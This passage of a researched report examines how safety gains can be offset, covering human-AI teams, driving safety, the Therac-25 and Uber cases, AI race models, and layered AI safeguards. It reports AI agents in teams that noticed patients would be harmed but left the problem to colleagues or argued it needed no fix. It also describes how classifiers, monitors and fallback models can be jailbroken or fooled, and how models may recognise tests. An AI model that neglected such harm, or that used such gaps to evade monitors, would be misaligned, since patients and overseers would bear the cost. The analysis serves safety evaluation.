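| Help | Correct decisions | Ten-point score | Seconds per résumé | Clicks per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 | 8.1 |
| Bad AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 | 8.7 |
| Good AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 | 8.2 |
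| Perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the bad AI did slightly better than those with the good one. Chance could easily explain the difference in correct decisions (p = 0.52), but is less likely to explain the difference in the ten-point score (p ≈ 0.05). The clearest result is that recruiters spent longer on each résumé with the bad AI. They also clicked on more sections, but not significantly more.

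The time figures only partly fit the theory. In the model, people check most when they have no useful machine, but recruiters with no AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with the good AI. The bad AI seems to have made people work harder than usual, perhaps because they were trying to tell when it was wrong.

Recruiters with the good AI rejected about a quarter of its recommendations and would have scored about ten points higher by accepting them all, so it is odd to say that they fell asleep at the wheel. Even with the perfect AI, recruiters got 15% of decisions wrong. Their own judgement was right only 72% of the time, whereas the model assumes perfect checking. Experienced recruiters gained more from the bad AI than from the good one, but inexperienced recruiters did not.

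The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time on their work when the AI is better, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse. It also measured accuracy in hiring, where mistakes rarely injure anyone.

### Trust that belongs to the old version

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when an AI improves but its users still expect the old version's mistakes. They imagine a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. It is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts it on those patients, so she makes wrong decisions that she would not have made with the old version.

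The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers inspected boxes for defects. An AI called Marvin judged whether each box was defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead have a computer find the correct answer, but earned nothing for doing so. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a rule that workers could learn, such as being wrong about every blue square.

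After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin made only some of its old mistakes, such as those on small blue squares. For others, it made new ones. The first group earned more than they would have without the update, and the second group earned less.

Under these pay rules, a more accurate Marvin can cost a worker most of their earnings. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 boxes in 100, all of them blue squares. A worker who knows this accepts his opinion on the other 80 and earns $3.20. If the new Marvin is wrong about 15 boxes, none of them blue squares, the same strategy gives 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns only 20 cents. If the 15 mistakes are all blue squares, the worker still earns $3.20, and could earn $3.40 after learning which blue squares Marvin now gets right.

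The workers partly recovered as they learned the new pattern, so most of the harm from outdated trust may come soon after an update. But they learned from immediate feedback on every box. A doctor may wait months to find out that a prediction was wrong, and may see too few mistakes to notice a pattern.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors, so users can safely go on trusting it wherever the old version was right. Ordinary training often produces much lower scores. The researchers trained simple models on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000. The new models were better at predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, but their compatibility scores were between 0.40 and 0.76. In the worst case, the new model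 was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right.

Developers can reduce this by giving new mistakes extra weight in training. If L is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, they minimise

L + λ·D,

where D equals L on cases that the old model got right and 0 on the others. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible. In the three tests, compatibility could rise somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility cost much more. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose mistakes users already know how to handle.

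### Radiologists and computer prompts

Long before modern AI, radiologists used computer programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, meant as a second look. In 2004, Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and Ayton reported that people reading mammograms with such a program missed more of the cancers it had failed to mark than similar readers working without it. Some readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was wrong.

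In 2013 the same researchers reanalysed a British study in which 50 people had read 180 mammograms with and without prompts. The prompts had made little difference on average, but they had opposite effects on two groups of readers. With prompts, the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones. The second effect is large, but it is based on six people and 15 cancers, and it came from an analysis that searched existing data for patterns. Both studies compared using a program with using none, so neither shows what happens when the program improves.

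The Swedish MASAI trial, which was far larger, gives a more favourable picture of modern AI. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend having two people read each mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. In the trial, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Women in the control group had two readers and no AI.

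An early analysis could count only the cancers that screening found, not those it missed. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These also include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

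Among about 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised false alarms equally often. If the AI made radiologists less careful, its benefits seem to have outweighed the harm. A small increase in interval cancers is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial also covered only one round of screening, which AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, lists as a limitation because the AI's influence could change over time.

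MASAI compared AI with no AI, so it cannot show whether a newer version would be safer still. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version MASAI used with a later one, on mammograms from women whose outcomes doctors already knew. The later version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. But it gave the highest score to 44.5% of the interval cancers, down from 45.0%.

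The update therefore improved the AI mainly on cancers that radiologists had already found. This could still help where only one radiologist reads the low-scoring mammograms. It could also do harm if radiologists came to trust low scores more, because more than half of the interval cancers still received low scores. The comparison did not include radiologists using the new version, so it could not detect either effect.

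### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

People who rely on a machine may also lose some of their skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The centres used AI on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

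The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

This was a before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the hospital studies of computerised ordering. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Another possible cause is that the doctors were busier, as they did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI. The number of advanced adenomas per patient stayed the same,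 so it is unclear how much the fall would affect deaths from cancer.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, patients as a group might still benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. Suppose the rate is 8.1 points above the original 28.4% in examinations with AI and 6 points below it in those without. The overall rate then rises if doctors use AI in more than about 43% of examinations. The danger would be greatest in hospitals where the AI is often unavailable.

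A later Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. Among experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

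The Norwegian trial's comparison was planned in advance and included more than three times as many examinations, so it deserves more weight. But it does not settle the question, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. The conditions also differed, since Polish doctors who worked without AI one day might have it again the next, while Norwegian doctors knew it was gone.

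### How often people and machines do worse together

Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse than their AI would have done alone, and other experiments have found similar results. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person to an AI tended to help when the person was better at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

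This is strong evidence against assuming that a human check always makes an AI's decisions better. It is much weaker evidence for reversals, because a team can do worse than its AI alone and still improve whenever the AI does. If an AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the team's rises from 82% to 85%, the human check goes from adding two percentage points to subtracting five, but the team is still more accurate than before.

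### Teams of AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a computer's command line to carry out tasks, increasingly check one another's work. They do not get tired, but they can still leave a check to someone else, much as Sagan feared guards would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model, using five models from the AI company Anthropic.

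In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating even the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445. So the agents had to choose how far to put safety before cost.

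One setup used a single agent for the whole job, and the other used a team of a manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

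The same pattern did not appear in a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Even on the sepsis task, a wider gap does not by itself show that better models made teams less safe, because the gap could also widen if single agents became safer while teams stayed the same.

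To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether it had seen that patients would come to harm, and whether it had tried to fix this. On the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem but said a colleague should deal with it, argued it did not need fixing, or ignored it.

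The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. It can happen even when every agent diligently follows instructions, because if each stays within its assigned task, none of them checks the whole. But an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work without permission can be dangerous too.

Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The difference shrank to 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it. This suggests that missing checks explain most of the gap, but does not prove it, because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but did not control which agents ran tests. On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap.

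The researchers then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. The table gives the average change in safety compared with an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
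| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change anyone's code. The safety document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each of them more cautious.

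Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Telling them to report problems to the manager did not either, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A lead worked much better on the sepsis task, probably because one agent had a clear duty to test the whole program and the authority to fix it. On the news task, a lead alone made almost no difference, but a lead with a document closed about two thirds of the gap.

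## Safety gains spent on speed, cost or riskier use

People who trust a machine may check its work less and use it in riskier ways. A driver with better brakes can save the extra stopping power for emergencies or use it to drive faster in the rain. Researchers call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a protection has made an activity safer. Companies can do something similar by removing a backup once another part seems good enough, or by using a better safeguard to justify a more dangerous product.

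### How much of the gain people spend

The total risk of an activity is the risk each time multiplied by the number of times. Suppose a driver makes 100 trips a year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident on each, which adds up to about 1% a year. New equipment then halves the risk per trip. The result depends on how much more the driver travels:

| Trips a year | Yearly risk | Result | f |
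|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | No offset | 0 |
| 150 | 0.75% | Partial offset | −0.5 |
| 200 | 1% | Full offset | −1 |
| 250 | 1.25% | Reversal | −1.5 |

The last column is a measure from Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, defined by

actual reduction in harm = (1 + f) × reduction expected if nobody changes behaviour.

Any value of f below −1 is a reversal. The driver who makes 250 trips might still prefer this outcome because he values the extra travel, but the pedestrians he passes face extra risk without that benefit.

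Cases where people offset only part of a safety gain are easy to find. In a 1976 experiment that Evans describes, drivers waiting at a junction chose the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. A car with stronger acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps.

Safety measures that increase the overall risk are rarer. The best example in Evans's review is a 1972 study of 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones. Over five years, vehicles hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per user was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. A larger American study by Zegeer and colleagues later found no difference on two-lane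 roads, but more accidents at painted crossings on busy multi-lane roads without other protection.

### Antilock brakes

When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels can lock, and the car then slides and can't be steered. Antilock brakes prevent this by releasing and reapplying the brakes many times a second. They work very well on test tracks, and one forecast in the 1980s was that fitting them to every German car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

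Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups crashed equally often but in different ways. The crashes antilock brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented, so total harm probably fell, though by less than the engineers expected.

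*Improved safety through improved technical measures*, which describes the same experiment, identifies six ways drivers used up the benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer. But the accident records came from 1981 to 1983, and the researchers observed drivers in 1985 and 1986, so they didn't see the behaviour that led to those crashes.

American crash records give a similar picture on a much larger scale. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, compared cars with and without antilock brakes between 1995 and 2007:

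| Type of crash | Change with antilock brakes |
|---|---|
| All crashes, fatal or not | −6% |
| All fatal crashes | −1% |
| Fatal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% |
| Fatal crashes in which the car left the road | +9% |
| The same, on wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% |

The 1% fall in fatal crashes could easily be chance. Something therefore offset almost all of the benefit in preventing deaths, but did not reverse it overall.

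It is unclear whether drivers offset the benefit of antilock brakes by taking more risks. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, secretly measured speeds on Ohio highways and looked up each car's brakes from its number plate. Cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. They concluded that drivers were not compensating in everyday traffic. That goes a bit far, since speeds on a divided highway reveal little about how people take a wet bend on a country road. On a test track, drivers who had learned what the brakes could do and practised hard braking did go faster. However, 18% of drivers in a national survey didn't know whether their car had antilock brakes, so they were unlikely to be compensating for them.

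Drivers may also have used the brakes badly, since many didn't know to keep pressing the pedal when it shook. Early studies found a 28% increase in fatal crashes off the road, and the increase was much smaller after publicity campaigns explained the system. Another theory was that panicking drivers could now steer off the road because their wheels no longer locked. Government experiments did produce violent swerves, but few cars left the road. Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the remaining crashes.

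Some of the benefit may be lost even if drivers don't change their behaviour, because a car that stops sooner leaves less room for the one behind it. Evans estimated that on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind.

### Helmets and seat belts

American football players adopted harder and better-padded helmets during the 1960s and 1970s. Between 1959–63 and 1971–75, bleeding inside the skull fell by 66% and deaths from head injuries by 42%, but fractures and dislocations of the neck rose by 204%, according to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching resource for emergency doctors. The usual explanation is that the helmet protected the head so well that players began ramming opponents headfirst. This technique, called spearing, caused 52% of quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) cases in 1971–75.

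Whether this was a reversal depends on how one weighs the injuries. Suppose there were 100 cases of bleeding in the skull and 40 broken or dislocated necks before the changes. Afterward there would be 34 cases of bleeding and 122 neck injuries, so the total would rise slightly, from 140 to 156, while fewer players died of head injuries. Other things besides helmets also changed in those years.

The effect of later rule changes supports the explanation, though. From 1976, new rules banned head-first tackling, but players kept their helmets. Rose (1986), in *Rules Change Said To Reduce Football Injuries*, reports that cases of permanent quadriplegia among high-school and college players fell from 34 in 1976 to 5 in 1984, and neck fractures and dislocations fell from 110 to 42.

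Seat belts are the strongest evidence against a general law of risk compensation. Laws requiring them reduced deaths by about as much as the belts' effectiveness in crashes implied, whereas the economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 that American drivers offset the entire benefit of new car-safety rules by driving more dangerously. Evans puts f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2. On a test track, putting on or taking off a belt made no detectable difference to people's speed. In 2003 Cohen and Einav found that as American states introduced belt laws, deaths fell among people in cars and did not clearly rise among pedestrians and cyclists.

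A seat belt helps a driver only in a crash, whereas better brakes, a faster car or a hard helmet let people do more in ordinary use. This hypothesis might explain much of the difference, but the Ohio speeds don't fit it especially well.

### Doing without the backup

An organisation can also lose a safety gain by cutting back another safeguard to save money. Suppose a machine's main control fails dangerously once in 1,000 treatments and a backup catches 99% of those failures, so patients are harmed once in 100,000 treatments. The manufacturer then makes the control ten times as reliable and removes the backup. Patients are now harmed once in 10,000 treatments, ten times as often as before. To make up for the missing backup, the control would have to be 100 times as reliable as the original.

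The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is the best-known case of relying on software in place of hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 were existing designs with a computer added. They could run without it, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which block the beam when it would be unsafe. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose to leave out some of the interlocks.

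AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 could not have revealed faults in the software, because its fault tree left out programming errors on the ground that testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without any justification. When a hospital reported a suspected overdose, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible.

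After the accidents, investigators found related software faults in the older Therac-20, where they had injured nobody because the machine still had its hardware interlocks. This is good evidence that the missing hardware mattered, but it doesn't show that interlocks would have prevented all six overdoses. Poor documentation, minimal testing of the software on its own and AECL's slow response also contributed, and Leveson and Turner warn that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake. Information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, there was no official accident inquiry. AECL overestimated the software, and nobody had measured it and shown it to be better than the hardware, so this is a case of misplaced confidence rather than a proven case of a better component making the system less safe.

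The repairs to the Therac-25 included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent protection against both hardware and software failures. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may fail along with the software it is meant to guard against.

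### The Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber's self-driving system switched off whenever that system was driving. The previous autumn, Uber had also stopped putting two people in each test car.

The NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), says that Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the system could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake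 hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether. The person in the driver's seat had been looking down, towards her phone, for most of the last six seconds.

Volvo simulated its own braking system in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a separate test with a dummy also found that a standard car would stop in time or slow down considerably.

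Investigators recorded that Uber turned off Volvo's braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. They did not give overconfidence in the new system as the reason. Still, Uber's replacement was worse than Volvo's system in some respects, and after the crash the two companies solved both problems and left Volvo's braking on.

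Uber's removal of the second operator is closer to a safety gain spent on something else. One person had watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording simpler, gave both jobs to one person, and was able to run more test cars. The board later concluded that removing the second person increased the demands on the first and took away a layer of protection. We can't know whether a colleague busy with a laptop would have seen the pedestrian, but they might well have objected to the driver using a phone.

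The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency. The board found that disabling Volvo's braking had increased the risk of testing on public roads, but did not list that decision as part of the probable cause.

### When rival developers spend a safety advance

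Like a driver with better brakes, an AI developer can use a safety gain to reduce risk or to raise performance. Competition adds pressure to raise performance, but a developer without competitors may still use the whole gain that way. Suppose a system's value equals its performance, p, unless it causes a disaster, which happens with probability hp and leaves it worth nothing. The developer maximises the expected value, p(1 − hp), by choosing p = 1/(2h), which makes the chance of disaster one half whatever h is. If a safety advance halves h, the developer doubles performance and the chance of disaster doesn't change. If the developer can't raise performance that far, the chance of disaster falls.

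Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a simple model of competition between AI developers in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each developer has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow development, so the developer with the highest c − s wins the race. The winner's s is the chance that it avoids a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each developer minds another winning. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

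Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.4. The leader can be 0.2 safer than its rival and still win. The rival will cut safety to get ahead until winning is no better for it than losing, which happens when its safety is 0.6 times the leader's. Both conditions hold when the rival's safety is 0.3 and the leader's is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

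The original model doesn't include a safety advance, but one is simple to add, and the result depends on the kind of advance. If the advance means that each unit of safety reduces speed by only 0.8 units, the leader can be 0.25 safer than its rival without falling behind. Its safety rises to 0.625 and the chance of disaster falls to 37.5%.

Now suppose that the advance makes skipped precautions less dangerous instead, so that the chance of disaster is h(1 − s):

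| h | Rival's precautions | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 40% |

A modest safety advance makes disaster more likely. The rival loses less by skipping precautions, so it skips more of them, and the leader has to do the same. Risk starts to fall again once the rival has no precautions left to drop. In this example, the advance does more good than harm only if it cuts the danger by more than about 37%. A leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution with or without the advance.

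These percentages are not forecasts, because in the model developers choose only once, know exactly how capable their rival is, and face no regulator or customer who punishes recklessness. In a different model, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), developers divide their spending between safety and performance. When the rivals were alike, cheaper computing made disaster more likely if performance grew faster than safety as spending increased. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have also studied how the danger depends on what rivals know about one another.

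Experimental evidence supports the idea that competition drives some of the risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and unsafe choices raised their own risk of a setback. Appetite for risk did not fully explain their decisions, which also depended on their early choices, their opponent's moves and the fear of falling behind. But the players risked only their own progress, whereas a disaster caused by a real developer could hurt everyone else.

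AI developers make some releases depend on safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make weapons of mass destruction, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them. OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology. However, OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is the kind of response the race models assume.

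In both releases, better safeguards helped clear the way for a more capable model, as the companies' policies intended. This is not evidence that total risk rose. If new safeguards cut the share of dangerous requests that get answered to a tenth, total risk rises only if each answer is more than ten times as harmful or if people make such requests much more often. The companies' announcements did not make that comparison.

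## What AI developers' tests of separate safeguards would miss

Companies that build the most capable AI models use several layers of safeguards and test many of them one at a time. A new version of one safeguard could pass its own test and still make the whole product less safe. Developers also test safeguards together, which makes them less likely to miss such a problem but does not rule it out.

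### The layers around a model

The innermost layer is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and respect limits on what it may do. Classifiers check what users ask and what the model writes, and block or divert anything that looks dangerous. Monitors watch longer stretches of the model's work, and people review some of the cases the monitors flag.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how these layers fit together. In riskier uses, classifiers read the model's activations as it writes. If the results suggest harmful output is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. In every conversation, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or hacking and passes them to a language model that applies OpenAI's rules. Another monitor reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning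 it writes before answering), and can pause or end a conversation. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one.

When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a query, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the flagged queries are harmless.

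### What developers test, and with which layers switched on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. The card makes clear which one Anthropic tested, so readers can tell whether a result describes the bare model or the protected product. OpenAI is just as open about its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), warning that the results cover only one layer of protection.

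The table summarises these two cards and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Fable 5.1.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | Mythos 5.1's answers to harmful requests; Opus 5.5's work as an agent without its production safeguards | Astra's answers to difficult requests and jailbreaks; the misuse monitor on its own set of cases |
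| Layers together | Attacks on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards; the model with the safety instructions it gets on claude.ai | Attacks on Astra with its safeguards, by OpenAI and outside firms; an outside test of biology requests |
| After a change | New attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards; the same biology safeguards on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | New activation classifiers for each model; old jailbreaks tried again on the new model |

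Developers have good reasons to test a layer alone. If an attacker gets past the classifiers, the model's own refusals are what is left, so developers need to know how good those are. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies should report tests from both before and after they add safety measures. At the time, OpenAI had published both for its model o1, Anthropic had published only the "before" tests for Claude 3.5, and Google had published only the "after" tests for Gemini 1.5. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some of each. Gemini 1.5 is several generations old, so its tests are weak evidence of what Google does today.

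The last row of the table matters most for reversals. OpenAI trains new activation classifiers for every model because the patterns they detect differ between models. A classifier that reads only text does not depend on those patterns, so a developer could carry it over unchanged, but its coverage would still depend on which harmful answers the new model writes. Reusing a safeguard, as Anthropic did for biology, is reasonable if someone checks it against the new model's failures.

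### A thousand harmful requests

Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot. The old model answers 20 of them, and a classifier stops 18 of those answers, so 2 get through. The developer then trains a new model that answers only 10, but the classifier stops only 5 of those answers, so 5 get through.

Separate tests would not reveal this. The model's testers would report that it had become twice as good. The classifier's testers would run it on their old test set of answers from the old model and find that it still stops 90%. Anyone who multiplied the two results would expect one harmful answer to get through.

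| | Old model | New model, predicted | New model, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Answers the classifier stops | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Answers that get through | 2 | 1 | 5 |

This could happen if the classifier were good at spotting openly dangerous answers but poor at spotting dangerous answers that looked like ordinary schoolwork. Safety training might remove most of the openly dangerous answers but add a few that looked like schoolwork.

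The easiest way to check whether the classifier still catches 90% of harmful answers is to run it on the new model's ten. If it did, it would miss five or more of them only about once in 600 tries, so five misses would be enough to show that something is wrong. Counting the harmful answers that get through the whole system would be less conclusive here, because chance could easily produce counts of 2 and 5 from 1,000 requests each.

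The source of the test requests also matters. Developers often build test sets from requests that earlier models handled badly, since a test that every model passes doesn't help much. Suppose the testers give the new model only the 20 requests that the old model answered. It answers seven of them, including the two whose answers the classifier always missed, so two harmful answers get through, the same number as before. The other three harmful answers that get through are responses to requests the old model refused, so the test set doesn't include them. Even a test of the complete system would miss the reversal if it used these 20 requests.

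OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks is biased toward attacks that work on older models. In the most serious biology category, Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 10.3%. OpenAI points out that the older models were bound to score badly, because the prompts came from programs instructed to defeat them. The result is good evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked on older models, but much weaker evidence about attacks that would work only on Astra. OpenAI rightly addressed this gap by also attacking Astra in new ways. It found some new jailbreaks and added protections against them.

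### Which test would expose which problem

A mismatch between a model and its classifier is only one way for a better layer to do harm. The others need different tests:

| Problem | What separate tests show | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers come to fail on the same requests | Both layers improve | Giving both layers the same requests and counting joint failures |
| New safety training weakens older training | The targeted risk falls | Repeating the tests for every risk on the final model |
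| Training resembles the test | The score improves | Tests that the developer writes after training |
| The model recognises tests | The score improves | Comparing tests with ordinary use |
| Flagged queries go to a weaker model | The classifier catches more | Attacking the product with the weaker model included |
| Reviewers check less carefully | The model makes fewer mistakes | Slipping known dangerous cases into reviewers' normal work |
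| A safeguard leads to riskier or wider use | Less harm per request | Counting harmful outcomes after release |

OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. This is a sensible precaution, but measuring how well it works requires counting the cases where both fail.

Tests of the main model cannot detect problems caused by switching to a weaker model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 worked on the fallback model. If so, a classifier that catches more queries, and so sends more of them to the fallback, could make the product easier to attack. Suppose attackers can fool the main model in 1 out of 1,000 sessions and the fallback model in 20 out of 1,000. If 5% of sessions go to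 the fallback, attackers succeed in about 2 sessions per 1,000. A more sensitive classifier that sends 10% there raises this to about 3. The extra sensitivity may still be worthwhile, since the weaker model also knows less that could help someone build a weapon.

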